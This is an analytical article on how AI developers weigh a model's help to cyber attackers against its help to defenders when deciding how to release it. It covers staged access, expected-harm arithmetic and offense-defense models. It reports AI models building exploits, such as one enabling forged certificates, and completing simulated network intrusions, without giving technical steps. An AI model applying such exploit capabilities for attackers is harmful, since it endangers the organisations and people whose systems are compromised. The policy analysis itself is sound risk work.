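# Weighing AI's help to attackers against its help to defenders in model release decisions

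## What help for attackers and help for defenders mean in a release decision

A release decision determines who may use a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, from what date and under what restrictions. The company that trained the model usually makes this decision, sometimes in consultation with a government. The decision becomes difficult when the model has dual-use abilities, meaning abilities that can be used both to cause harm and to protect against it. Computer security is the best-documented case. A criminal trying to break into a network and an engineer defending it both need to know where its software is weak, so a model that can find those weaknesses is useful to both.

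Researchers call this kind of help uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with a model than without it. Uplift is offensive when it helps people trying to cause harm and defensive when it helps people trying to prevent it, and one release changes both. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, treats the developer as the first player to move, setting the access that the attacker and defender each have. The attacker and defender then compete using abilities from the same system.

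*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, states that firms "must also weigh and consider defender benefits" when they manage the risk of cyberattacks. To do this, a company needs an aggregation rule, which turns estimates of how much a model helps attackers and defenders into a choice among release options. A company that has never written down such a rule still acts on one, because each decision to release or withhold a model implies some view of how much harm a given benefit can justify.

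### One flaw, two uses

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake. Both exploits and patches start with someone finding the vulnerability.

wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that runs on billions of devices, had such a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, found it and built an exploit with which an attacker could have forged the digital certificates that vouch for a website's identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May of that year, a fake bank site would then have looked perfectly legitimate to a visitor. The flaw now has a patch. In a thief's hands the same search would have been offensive uplift;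 in the hands of a security team it was defensive uplift, and the model's work could have been identical up to the moment when somebody decided what to do with the result. Even the exploit has a protective use, since it proves to the people who maintain the software that the flaw is real.

Developers therefore cannot easily train one ability and leave out the other. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for exploitation. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which improved both patching and exploiting, but not at the same rate. A judgment about which side a model favours can thus go out of date with the next model. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding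 and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the researchers gave each model a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

The balance between attack and defense can also change with the software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (models with tools for acting on a computer) try to attack and repair the same 209 publicly known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did better at repair, with 161 attacks and 175 repairs, though chance could explain that gap. In five other pieces of software, with flaws that had no public solution, repair scores were higher in two and attack scores in three. The experiment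 measured what the agents did alone, not how much they would help a human attacker or security team.

Some of the imbalance between attackers and defenders does not come from the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points to a long-standing asymmetry in security work, where an attacker needs one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that defence takes more coordination, and that a single system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. But Carlini and colleagues cite the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did help attackers find flaws, but they are now a standard part of defence. The *International AI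 Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more.

Once someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers know what they must repair, even if repairing it takes more work than finding it. Knowledge about a dangerous pathogen does not identify a remedy in the same way, so protection depends on separate and slower work, such as developing vaccines, monitoring disease and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

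### Baselines and marginal risk

Uplift is always measured against an alternative. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with either the model or existing tools, such as a search engine, and compare their results. Suppose 5 of 50 novices find a planted flaw with existing tools and 20 of 50 find it with the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points for those people on that task, compared with those tools.

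Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, which is the situation the model is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which applies the idea to models that anyone can download, allows several baselines, including older technology and models that a company keeps on its own servers. If fuzzers already find a certain kind of flaw, a model that also finds it adds little risk. Benefits should be measured against a baseline too, because a security team with good scanners gains only from what the model finds that the scanners miss.

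How much risk a model appears to add can depend on the baseline. A model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine may add almost no risk compared with an equally capable rival. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools and models people already have.

### The release options

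A company's choices range from public release, which gives everyone access at once, to withholding, which gives nobody outside the company access. Defenders-first release falls between them: it gives vetted defenders access for a period and then gives everyone access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the best-known attempt at a defenders-first release. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic did not plan to release that model to the public, but it intended to offer models of the same class widely once it had strong enough safeguards.

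Developers can give different users different levels of access to a model. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. The public form, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, while selected defenders received Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, has fewer options because it cannot recall the copies people have already made.

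### Why two measurements do not make a decision

Even the best available measurements of both uplifts don't tell a developer which is larger in terms of harm. The first problem is units. In the experiment by Heldt and colleagues, an attack passed if it reproduced the visible effects of a flaw, and a repair passed if the patched program could be built and no longer showed them. The difference between the 201 attacks and 178 repairs that passed is not an amount of harm, since one exploit against a library on billions of devices could outweigh a hundred patches to obscure programs. A program can also remain unsafe after a repair passes. In 92 of 524 test intervals during defensive work, a different exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working. Counts of discoveries have a similar weakness. By May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities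 with Mythos Preview. Only those that an attacker would otherwise have found and used represent harm averted, and nobody knows how many there are.

Help to attackers and help to defenders can both be measured in money, but this requires many assumptions about what attacks do to their victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly economic damage from the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Its nine models deal with the attackers' side, and a release decision also requires an estimate of the help to defenders in money.

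Even when measured in dollars, the gains and losses fall on different people. A large bank with a security department may avoid a fraud because it had early access to a model, while a small hospital without access may suffer an attack that the model made cheaper. The bank's saving does not reimburse the hospital, and anyone who adds the two amounts together has accepted the exchange on the hospital's behalf. Vetting organisations for access can widen the gap. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements and so lose access to a model that would have protected them.

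The effects also arrive at different times, which a single total for each side would hide. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works. A defender has to confirm the flaw, report it, wait for a patch and then wait for users to install it. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 serious flaws in freely available software to its maintainers, and 75 had patches. Many of the reports were only weeks old, which explains some of the shortfall, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Bengio and colleagues describe a further delay for defenders in critical sectors, who, unlike attackers, need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they depend on it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but think attackers could benefit more at first, which is the reason for giving defenders a head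 start.

The estimates also differ in how certain they are. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change one type of attack. The experts' probability estimates were fairly close, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, differed far more, and the spread grew as the AI's assumed ability rose. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact figures in decisions for now. Evidence about real attacks is also hard to interpret, because a rise in reported incidents may come from AI, better detection or some unrelated cause. On the defenders' side, a developer can count patches with some confidence but still have little idea what each one is worth. There is hardly any record from which to estimate how often the largest disasters occur. The uncertainty is even greater in biology, because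 laws and treaties restrict direct tests and researchers often have to study harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones.

### Four ways to combine them

Aggregation rules fall into four families. The first subtracts the expected harm a release causes from the expected harm it averts, where expected harm is the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. The second gives extra weight to harm caused or to bad outcomes, and its extreme form, minimax, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The third rules out every option with too great a chance of catastrophe, then compares the benefits of the rest. The fourth sets a separate threshold for each side, so a large gain for defenders cannot make up for exceeding the limit on help to attackers.

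These rules can disagree about identical facts. An example with invented numbers makes the disagreement easier to trace.

### An invented example

A developer has a model that is very good at finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. The developer must choose between releasing it publicly, releasing it to defenders first and withholding it, and believes the world will be in one of three states. It gives a 60% probability to defence keeping up, which means that patches reach most users before attackers can do much with the flaws. It gives 39% to attackers leading, with exploits spreading faster than repairs, and 1% to disaster, in which attacks do damage on a scale that ordinary security work cannot contain.

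The table gives the harm that each option causes and averts, in billions of dollars a year, compared with withholding the model. The signed figure in each cell is the net harm averted (harm averted minus harm caused), so a positive number means the option leads to less harm than withholding.

| State | Probability | Public release | Defenders-first release | Withholding |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Defence keeps up | 60% | causes 10, averts 40: **+30** | causes 4, averts 28: **+24** | **0** |
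| Attackers lead | 39% | causes 40, averts 20: **−20** | causes 10, averts 16: **+6** | **0** |
| Disaster | 1% | causes 800, averts 0: **−800** | causes 300, averts 0: **−300** | **0** |

Public release does best if defenders keep up with attackers, releasing to defenders first does best if attackers are ahead, and withholding the model does best in a disaster scenario. No option is best in every scenario, so the choice depends on how the developer combines the results across scenarios.

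Withholding is the baseline, so its column is zero by construction, however much damage attackers do with the tools they already have. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide, but warns that the cost is hard to estimate. The best outcome in the table would reduce that annual cost by about 6%, and the worst would more than double it.

The example simplifies real decisions by assuming that the developer's choice changes how much harm occurs in each state but not how likely each state is. A real public release might itself make it more likely that attackers lead, and a well-run period of early access might make it less likely. The defenders-first column also takes the effect of the head start as given, without specifying how long it lasts or how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

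The table has a larger omission that could change the choice: it counts only security. The same model might also write software, help design drugs or earn revenue for its developer. Counting those benefits would make both forms of release look better compared with withholding the model. Public release would probably gain the most, because it reaches the most people soonest.

The table also leaves out rival models. In May 2026 Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. If one of them releases an equal model next month, attackers will have those capabilities whatever this developer does, and much of the harm in the "causes" figures would happen anyway. The figures for harm averted would shrink if defenders could use the rival's model just as well, but they could grow if withholding this developer's model left defenders without a tool they needed against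 attackers using the rival's model.

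## Subtracting expected harm averted from expected harm caused

The most familiar aggregation rule calculates a release's net benefit by subtracting the expected harm it would cause from the expected harm it would avert. The developer chooses the release option with the largest net benefit, or withholds the model if the net benefit of every option is negative. The rule is compensatory, meaning enough defensive benefit can make up for any amount of offensive harm.

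### How the calculation works

Security analysts usually estimate harm separately for each attack route, meaning one way of attacking one kind of victim. Phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords) is one route, and ransomware (locking a company's files and demanding payment) is another. For each route:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

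A new model can change all three factors, so the analyst calculates their product with and without the model, then adds up the differences across routes. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. If a model lets them make 1,200 attempts and succeed 12% of the time, the harm rises to $14.4 million, of which the model has caused $4.4 million.

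The same formula gives the harm averted. A patch lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a faster response lowers the harm per success. But an analyst who estimates the attackers' and defenders' gains separately can get the wrong answer, because the factors multiply. For example, a model might raise attempts at the same fraud to 1,200 and also help defenders push the success rate down to 8%. The attackers' gain alone would add $2 million of harm and the defenders' gain alone would remove $2 million, so the separate estimates cancel. But the two gains together reduce the harm by $400,000, to $9.6 million, because better defences also stop some of the extra attempts.

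*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns the formula into a six-step procedure. Analysts choose representative attack scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the harm attackers would do with little or no AI. They then pick indicators of a model's ability, such as test scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each part. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible yearly losses instead of one figure.

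Murray and colleagues applied this procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased the harm from seven of them. No single factor explained the increase. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts estimated success rates close to those given by human experts but predicted less total harm, and this gap grew as the test tasks became harder.

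The subtraction rule uses only averages, so two releases with the same average net harm count as equal, even if one carries a small chance of an enormous loss.

### The rule applied to the example

Multiplying each harm figure in the invented example by the probability of its state (60%, 39% or 1%) gives these totals, in billions of dollars a year.

| State | Public release: caused | Public release: averted | Defenders-first: caused | Defenders-first: averted |
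|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defence keeps up | 6.0 | 24.0 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Attackers lead | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6.24 |
| Disaster | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | 29.6 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 23.04 |
| **Net benefit** | | **2.2** | | **13.74** |

The developer should therefore choose defenders-first release. Public release averts $8.76 billion more harm than defenders-first release does, but it causes $20.3 billion more.

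Public release is still slightly better than withholding, but its net benefit would disappear if the harm averted were 7% lower than estimated. For defenders-first release, the harm averted would have to be about 60% lower than estimated to eliminate the net benefit.

The probability of disaster matters even more. Suppose the developer raises it and lowers the probability of "attackers lead" by the same amount, leaving the chance that defence keeps up at 60%. Public release then does worse than withholding once the probability of disaster passes about 1.28%, while defenders-first release does better than withholding until about 5.5%. Developers have hardly any past disasters to learn from, so none could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 1.3% chance.

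With the probability of disaster held at 1%, public release ranks first in this example only if the developer puts the chance that defence keeps up above about 96%.

### A dollar estimate of harm caused

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the formula to estimate that attackers could cause an additional $67.9 billion in harm a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface. They wanted a common scale for comparing companies' capability thresholds, and they say the calculation does not determine release decisions. It is still a good test of the subtraction rule because it works out one side of the subtraction in detail.

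The calculation starts from the present cost of cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates this at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

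Because the $500 billion includes security spending, a model could reduce "harm" by making protection cheaper, even if it stopped no attacks. That saving is a real benefit, but it is not what most people mean by helping defenders.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten attack routes and estimated how many extra attacks a public model would add to each. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, for a total of $80 billion. They assume public access would add 20% more attempts, 12% of which would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in losses. The table below combines the ten routes into four groups, in billions of dollars a year.

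| Attack routes | Harm without AI | Harm added by public access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing and simple malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | 150 | 18.0 |
| Attacks on hardened organisations, suppliers and infrastructure | 90 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

The first two rows, which cover common and mostly low-skill crime, supply 73% of the added harm. That share results from how Anterola and colleagues set up the model. They chose the figures for the ten routes to sum to $500 billion, and they describe all the parameter values as their own priors, meaning starting assumptions that illustrate the method. The headline figure is also proportional to the $500 billion, so it would be $13.6 billion at one end of the confidence interval and $135.8 billion at the other.

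The result can depend heavily on a single input, such as the success rate for attacks on large firms. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues used a rate of 60%. They also tried multiplying separate estimates for each phase of an attack, some taken from a ransomware study, and got 8.4%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would cut the third row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

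The headline estimate of $67.9 billion could be much too low because it covers only the extra attempts and assumes that existing attempts keep their old success rates. If the criminals already making attempts also used the model and reached the higher success rates in the first three rows, the same inputs would give about $164 billion. Attempts might also grow far more than 20% if AI agents could run attacks without people.

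*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, covers a single route, worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It concludes that worms that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars of harm a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare exploits such worms need. Anterola and colleagues estimate only $0.25 billion for all their most advanced routes combined. The results are compatible because Anterola and colleagues assume that a model like Mythos Preview gives little help with the most advanced attacks, while the worm study estimates the harm if a model gave a great deal of help.

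### Adding the defenders' side

Anterola and colleagues set defensive uplift to zero and call their result gross harm, not net harm. They acknowledge that such a model would also help defenders, and they judge that defenders' AI is most mature against common crime, which accounts for most of the estimated harm. To test how much the omission matters, they reduced the added harm from common crime by 25%, 50% and 75%. The total fell from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion respectively. Removing all the added harm from common crime would still leave $18.25 billion from the more advanced routes.

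These offsets cannot show that a release does more good than harm, however much the model helps defenders. Each one removes a share of the harm that the model adds, which can at most bring that harm to zero.

But defenders can also use the model against the $500 billion of cybercrime that already happens. Cutting that existing harm by about 13.6% would avert $67.9 billion, which would offset the headline estimate of added harm. This percentage doesn't depend on the true cost of cybercrime, because the added harm is proportional to that cost. Nobody has shown that a public release would produce such a cut. Anterola and colleagues did not estimate the reduction, but they call a matching model of defensive uplift "necessary work".

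Their comparison of release options also leaves out benefits, so restricting access appears to have no downside. They assume that publishing a model's weights would double the harm compared with a public interface, and that limiting access to vetted users would reduce the harm to about $0.3 billion. A full subtraction would also need to adjust for the help that defenders lose. In the invented example, defenders-first release causes 69% less harm than public release but also averts 28% less.

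### Subtracting within routes or across them

An analyst who has estimates for both sides must still decide whether to subtract across all attack routes or within each one. One method is to total the harm caused and the harm averted across all routes, then subtract once. Another is to subtract within each route and not let a net benefit in one offset a net harm in another.

The figures from Anterola and colleagues show how pooling all harms can give a different result from subtracting route by route. If public access to the model cut existing harm from common crime by 30% and did nothing against advanced attacks, it would avert $78 billion in harm. Pooling would then give a net benefit of $10.1 billion, which favours release. Subtracting route by route would give a large net benefit for victims of common crime, but a net harm of $18.25 billion for large firms and other targets of advanced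 attacks.

Pooling has a precedent in established risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. The paper adds that AI risks differ so much in kind, from financial loss to violations of rights, that it is unclear how to combine them.

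Subtracting within routes makes it harder to overlook a group that loses, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the routes. If "cybercrime" is a single route, the method is the same as pooling. If every industry and country has its own set of routes, some will almost certainly show a net harm, and a developer who refused to accept any would never release anything. Routes also affect one another. Criminals can use stolen passwords to plant ransomware, so a defence against phishing also averts some of the harm counted under ransomware.

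### What counts as harm averted

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defenders-first release of Mythos Preview, has produced some evidence about how much AI helps defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared technology firms that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

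An analyst who assigned a value to every repaired flaw would record a large benefit from these results, but one who counted exploited flaws would record none. Either could be wrong, because attackers might have found some of the extra flaws after the month that Mosk measured and might never have found others. Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers could exploit them.

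Independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws reported about half as many in the code of firms in the programme, and more in the code of other firms. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms that never used the model, and an estimate based only on the participants would miss it.

Bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay for reports of security flaws, offer a ready-made price for defensive work. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 real flaws for which organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485, and credited an agent with the bounty for each flaw it found or repaired. The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, but the results show why a count of repairs can mislead about their value. One agent repaired 50% of the flaws, worth $4,420 in bounties, while another repaired 60%, worth $11,285.

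In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best agent wrote working exploits for 67.5% of the flaws, but the researchers left the damage from attacks out of their dollar totals because it is "harder to quantify". Their dollar figures therefore cover only the defenders' side and can't be used to calculate net harm.

A bounty is also a poor measure of the harm a repair averts. The organisation chooses how much to pay, and that amount may not reflect the harm an attack would have done to its customers. A volunteer project may pay very little for a report of a flaw in software that millions of people use.

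### Putting a price on lives and benefits

Fraud losses are naturally measured in dollars, but a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital can also kill people. To count deaths in dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

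The dollar value placed on a life can determine whether a release has a net benefit. Suppose the disaster in the invented example would also kill 20,000 people, whom the original figures left out. At $10 million per life, their deaths add $200 billion to the harm in that state, which has a 1% probability, so they add $2 billion to the expected harm. Public release still has an expected net benefit of $0.2 billion, but at $12 million per life it has an expected net harm of $0.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues avoid converting lives to dollars for biological attacks by counting casualties directly, but a developer who wants to subtract lives lost from money saved has to make the conversion.

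Benefits also have to be valued. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit society should receive for each death an activity causes. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to shipping, using revenue as the measure of benefit. To illustrate with invented numbers, if airlines earned $1 billion for every death, a type of ship that earned $3 billion a year could cause up to three deaths a year.

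As Koessler and colleagues point out, revenue misses many of AI's potential benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. It is also a poor measure of security benefits. A developer that uses its model to repair a free encryption library may earn nothing, although the repair protects everyone who relies on the library. Subscriptions bought by criminals would count as a benefit.

Analysts also have to decide which effects to include. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on risk could cover direct effects, such as harm that malicious users cause, but not indirect ones, such as job losses. The same boundary should apply to benefits, because counting only direct harms but every distant benefit of cheaper software would in itself bias the result towards release.

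### Treating every dollar alike

Subtraction gives a dollar of harm caused the same weight as a dollar of harm averted. By this measure, a developer that fails to prevent $1 billion of fraud by withholding a model has done as badly as one that enables $1 billion of fraud by releasing a model. Law and everyday morality, however, often hold people more responsible for harm they help to cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

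The rule also assumes that harm is linear, so that one loss of $800 billion is no worse than 800 separate losses of $1 billion. Insurers and repair crews might cope with the separate losses over several years, yet fail if the same damage came all at once. Some regulators reject linearity for this reason. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. If the limits treated harm as linear, the limit for an accident that kills 100 people would be 1 in a million, but it is 1 in 10 million.

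### Choosing the baseline

Experts disagree about which baseline to use for the two sides of the subtraction. Koessler and colleagues ask whether to compare against a world with no AI systems or one with current systems, and whether current systems should include the developer's own earlier models or only its competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers already use several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and rival models.

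*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of releasing model weights, shows that the effect of a release also depends on how quickly each side could find a substitute. A side that would soon have a similar tool anyway gains less from the release. In one of the study's examples, defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, and the release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. In another, attackers find substitutes faster, but the model is so much more useful for attack that they still gain slightly more than defenders.

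This can change the result in the invented example. Suppose that, without the release, attackers would use other models to do 80% of the harm that public release causes, while defenders could avert only 40% of the harm that it averts. The release is then responsible for $5.9 billion of harm caused and $19.1 billion of harm averted, so its net benefit rises from $2.2 billion to $13.2 billion. If the percentages are swapped, the release does a net harm of $11.4 billion, even though the model's abilities are the same.

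A baseline that includes rival models can also let risk build up. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each adding 5% to the cost of cybercrime compared with the situation just before its release. Each developer can say that it added only 5%, but the total has risen by 63%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count models their competitors have not yet released, every company could justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the recklessness it expects from the others.

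A baseline fixed at some past date would prevent this. European transport regulators use something similar when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. But with a fixed baseline, harm that would have happened anyway can be attributed to the release, which can lead a developer to withhold a model that defenders need without making anyone safer. Calculating the result against both baselines is probably most informative, since the one that includes current rivals can be used to estimate what this release would change, and the fixed one to measure how far the whole industry has moved.

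### Gains to some and losses to others

The subtraction rule treats victims and beneficiaries as interchangeable. The standard defence from economists is that if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, the change makes society richer as a whole, and governments can deal with the distribution separately. In the invented example, those who gain from public release could in theory pay $29.6 billion to those who lose and keep $2.2 billion.

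Nobody collects money from the companies a model protected to compensate the victims of attacks it assisted. The victims usually cannot show which model the attacker used, and companies that avoided an attack may not know that they did, so they have no particular reason to think they owe anyone money.

Another defence is that gains and losses even out over many decisions, so that people who lose from one release will gain from the next. This is less convincing if the same people keep losing, and under a defenders-first release, much the same organisations are likely to lack early access from one model to the next. Mosk found a similar divide between countries, with the restricted release of Mythos Preview improving software security at the American firms that had access but not at the Chinese and Russian firms that did not.

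The same dollar loss can also harm some victims more than others. A large bank can absorb a $2 million theft, but a theft of that size could close a small clinic. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer victims, and can still subtract harm averted from harm caused. But someone has to choose the weights and find out who the victims would be, which the estimates by attack route show only roughly.

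### Whether other rules avoid these prices

Many people object to putting a dollar value on lives, or to offsetting one group's losses with another group's savings. Defenders of the subtraction rule reply that every other rule does both implicitly, and Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about companies' current decisions.

In the invented example, a developer that looked only at security, accepted all the estimates and still withheld the model would give up $23.04 billion of averted harm to avoid causing $9.3 billion. It would be acting as if a dollar of harm caused outweighed about $2.48 of harm averted, though it might never have chosen or even considered that ratio.

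The reply is right that no decision is free of such trade-offs, but it does not show that subtraction is the best way to make them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and to harms that nobody can quantify. A precise figure for net benefit can hide how little anyone knows about the numbers behind it. Subtraction also assumes that enough benefit can outweigh any risk, which some people reject. If a developer would refuse to accept a certain chance of mass death for any amount of benefit, no weighting of harm against benefit can represent its position.

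One practical advantage of publishing figures is that other people can challenge them. When a company publishes the value it places on a life, or the share of cybercrime it expects defenders to prevent, a regulator or a hospital can argue that the figure is wrong. If the company announces only its decision, outsiders can infer very little about its values from that single decision. The developer that withheld the model in the example might have given harm caused 2.5 times as much weight as harm averted, or 100 times as much.

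## Why the order of access changes the result

Subtracting the harm a release averts from the harm it causes assumes that an analyst can estimate the two separately. For software flaws, both often depend on whether attackers build an exploit before defenders deliver a patch. Suppose a new model lets attackers build an exploit in 10 days and lets defenders deliver a patch to users in 14. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers have four days to use the exploit. If defenders get it a week earlier, the patch arrives three days before the exploit is ready, and the flaw does no harm. A trial that measured how much the model speeds up each side would give the same results in both cases.

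Releasing a model to defenders first opens a capability gap, which is the difference between what defenders can do with their AI and what attackers can do with theirs. The gap lasts as long as attackers have only weaker models. Public release leaves no gap because it gives everyone the same model.

### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Even without a head start, the same improvement on both sides can help attackers in one situation and defenders in another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a simple model of zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, then on average:

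zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 10 flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a thinly spread army leaves gaps but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

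The table applies their formula to two invented cases in which an AI model helps each side find three more flaws. It gives the average number of zero-days under three patterns of access.

| Flaws each side finds | Neither has the model | Both have it | Only defenders have it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 without the model, 5 with it | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 without the model, 8 with it | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

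Giving the model to both sides makes the program less safe in the first row and safer in the second. As in the earlier fraud calculation, adding up separately measured uplifts would not show this. In the second row, there are 1.5 more zero-days if only attackers have the model and 1.5 fewer if only defenders do. These effects add up to zero, but giving the model to both sides results in 0.9 fewer zero-days.

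Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated tools for finding software flaws to be ambiguous. More effort spent looking for flaws could help attackers at first, but automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws as one another, which helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

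*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that this result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers in the example find eight flaws while defenders still find two, the number of zero-days rises to 6.4. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once a defender knows about it, which ignores delays in patching.

### When defenders can use a head start

Defenders benefit from early knowledge only if they can turn it into protection. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when they can. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI compared its policy to responsible disclosure in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker first and the public later, usually after 90 days. Critics also drew on computer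 security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that both sides assumed conditions that hold for software flaws but may not hold elsewhere. Publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. It does little for those who would have made it anyway or who lack the skill to use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they would have made the discovery themselves and can use it, as well as on whether a remedy exists and how much it costs to distribute.

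Software does well by these tests, since programmers can often write and send out a patch within weeks. Locks do badly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace every lock in the system. Biology can also do badly, even if defenders have much more capable models than attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable model for predicting proteins might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

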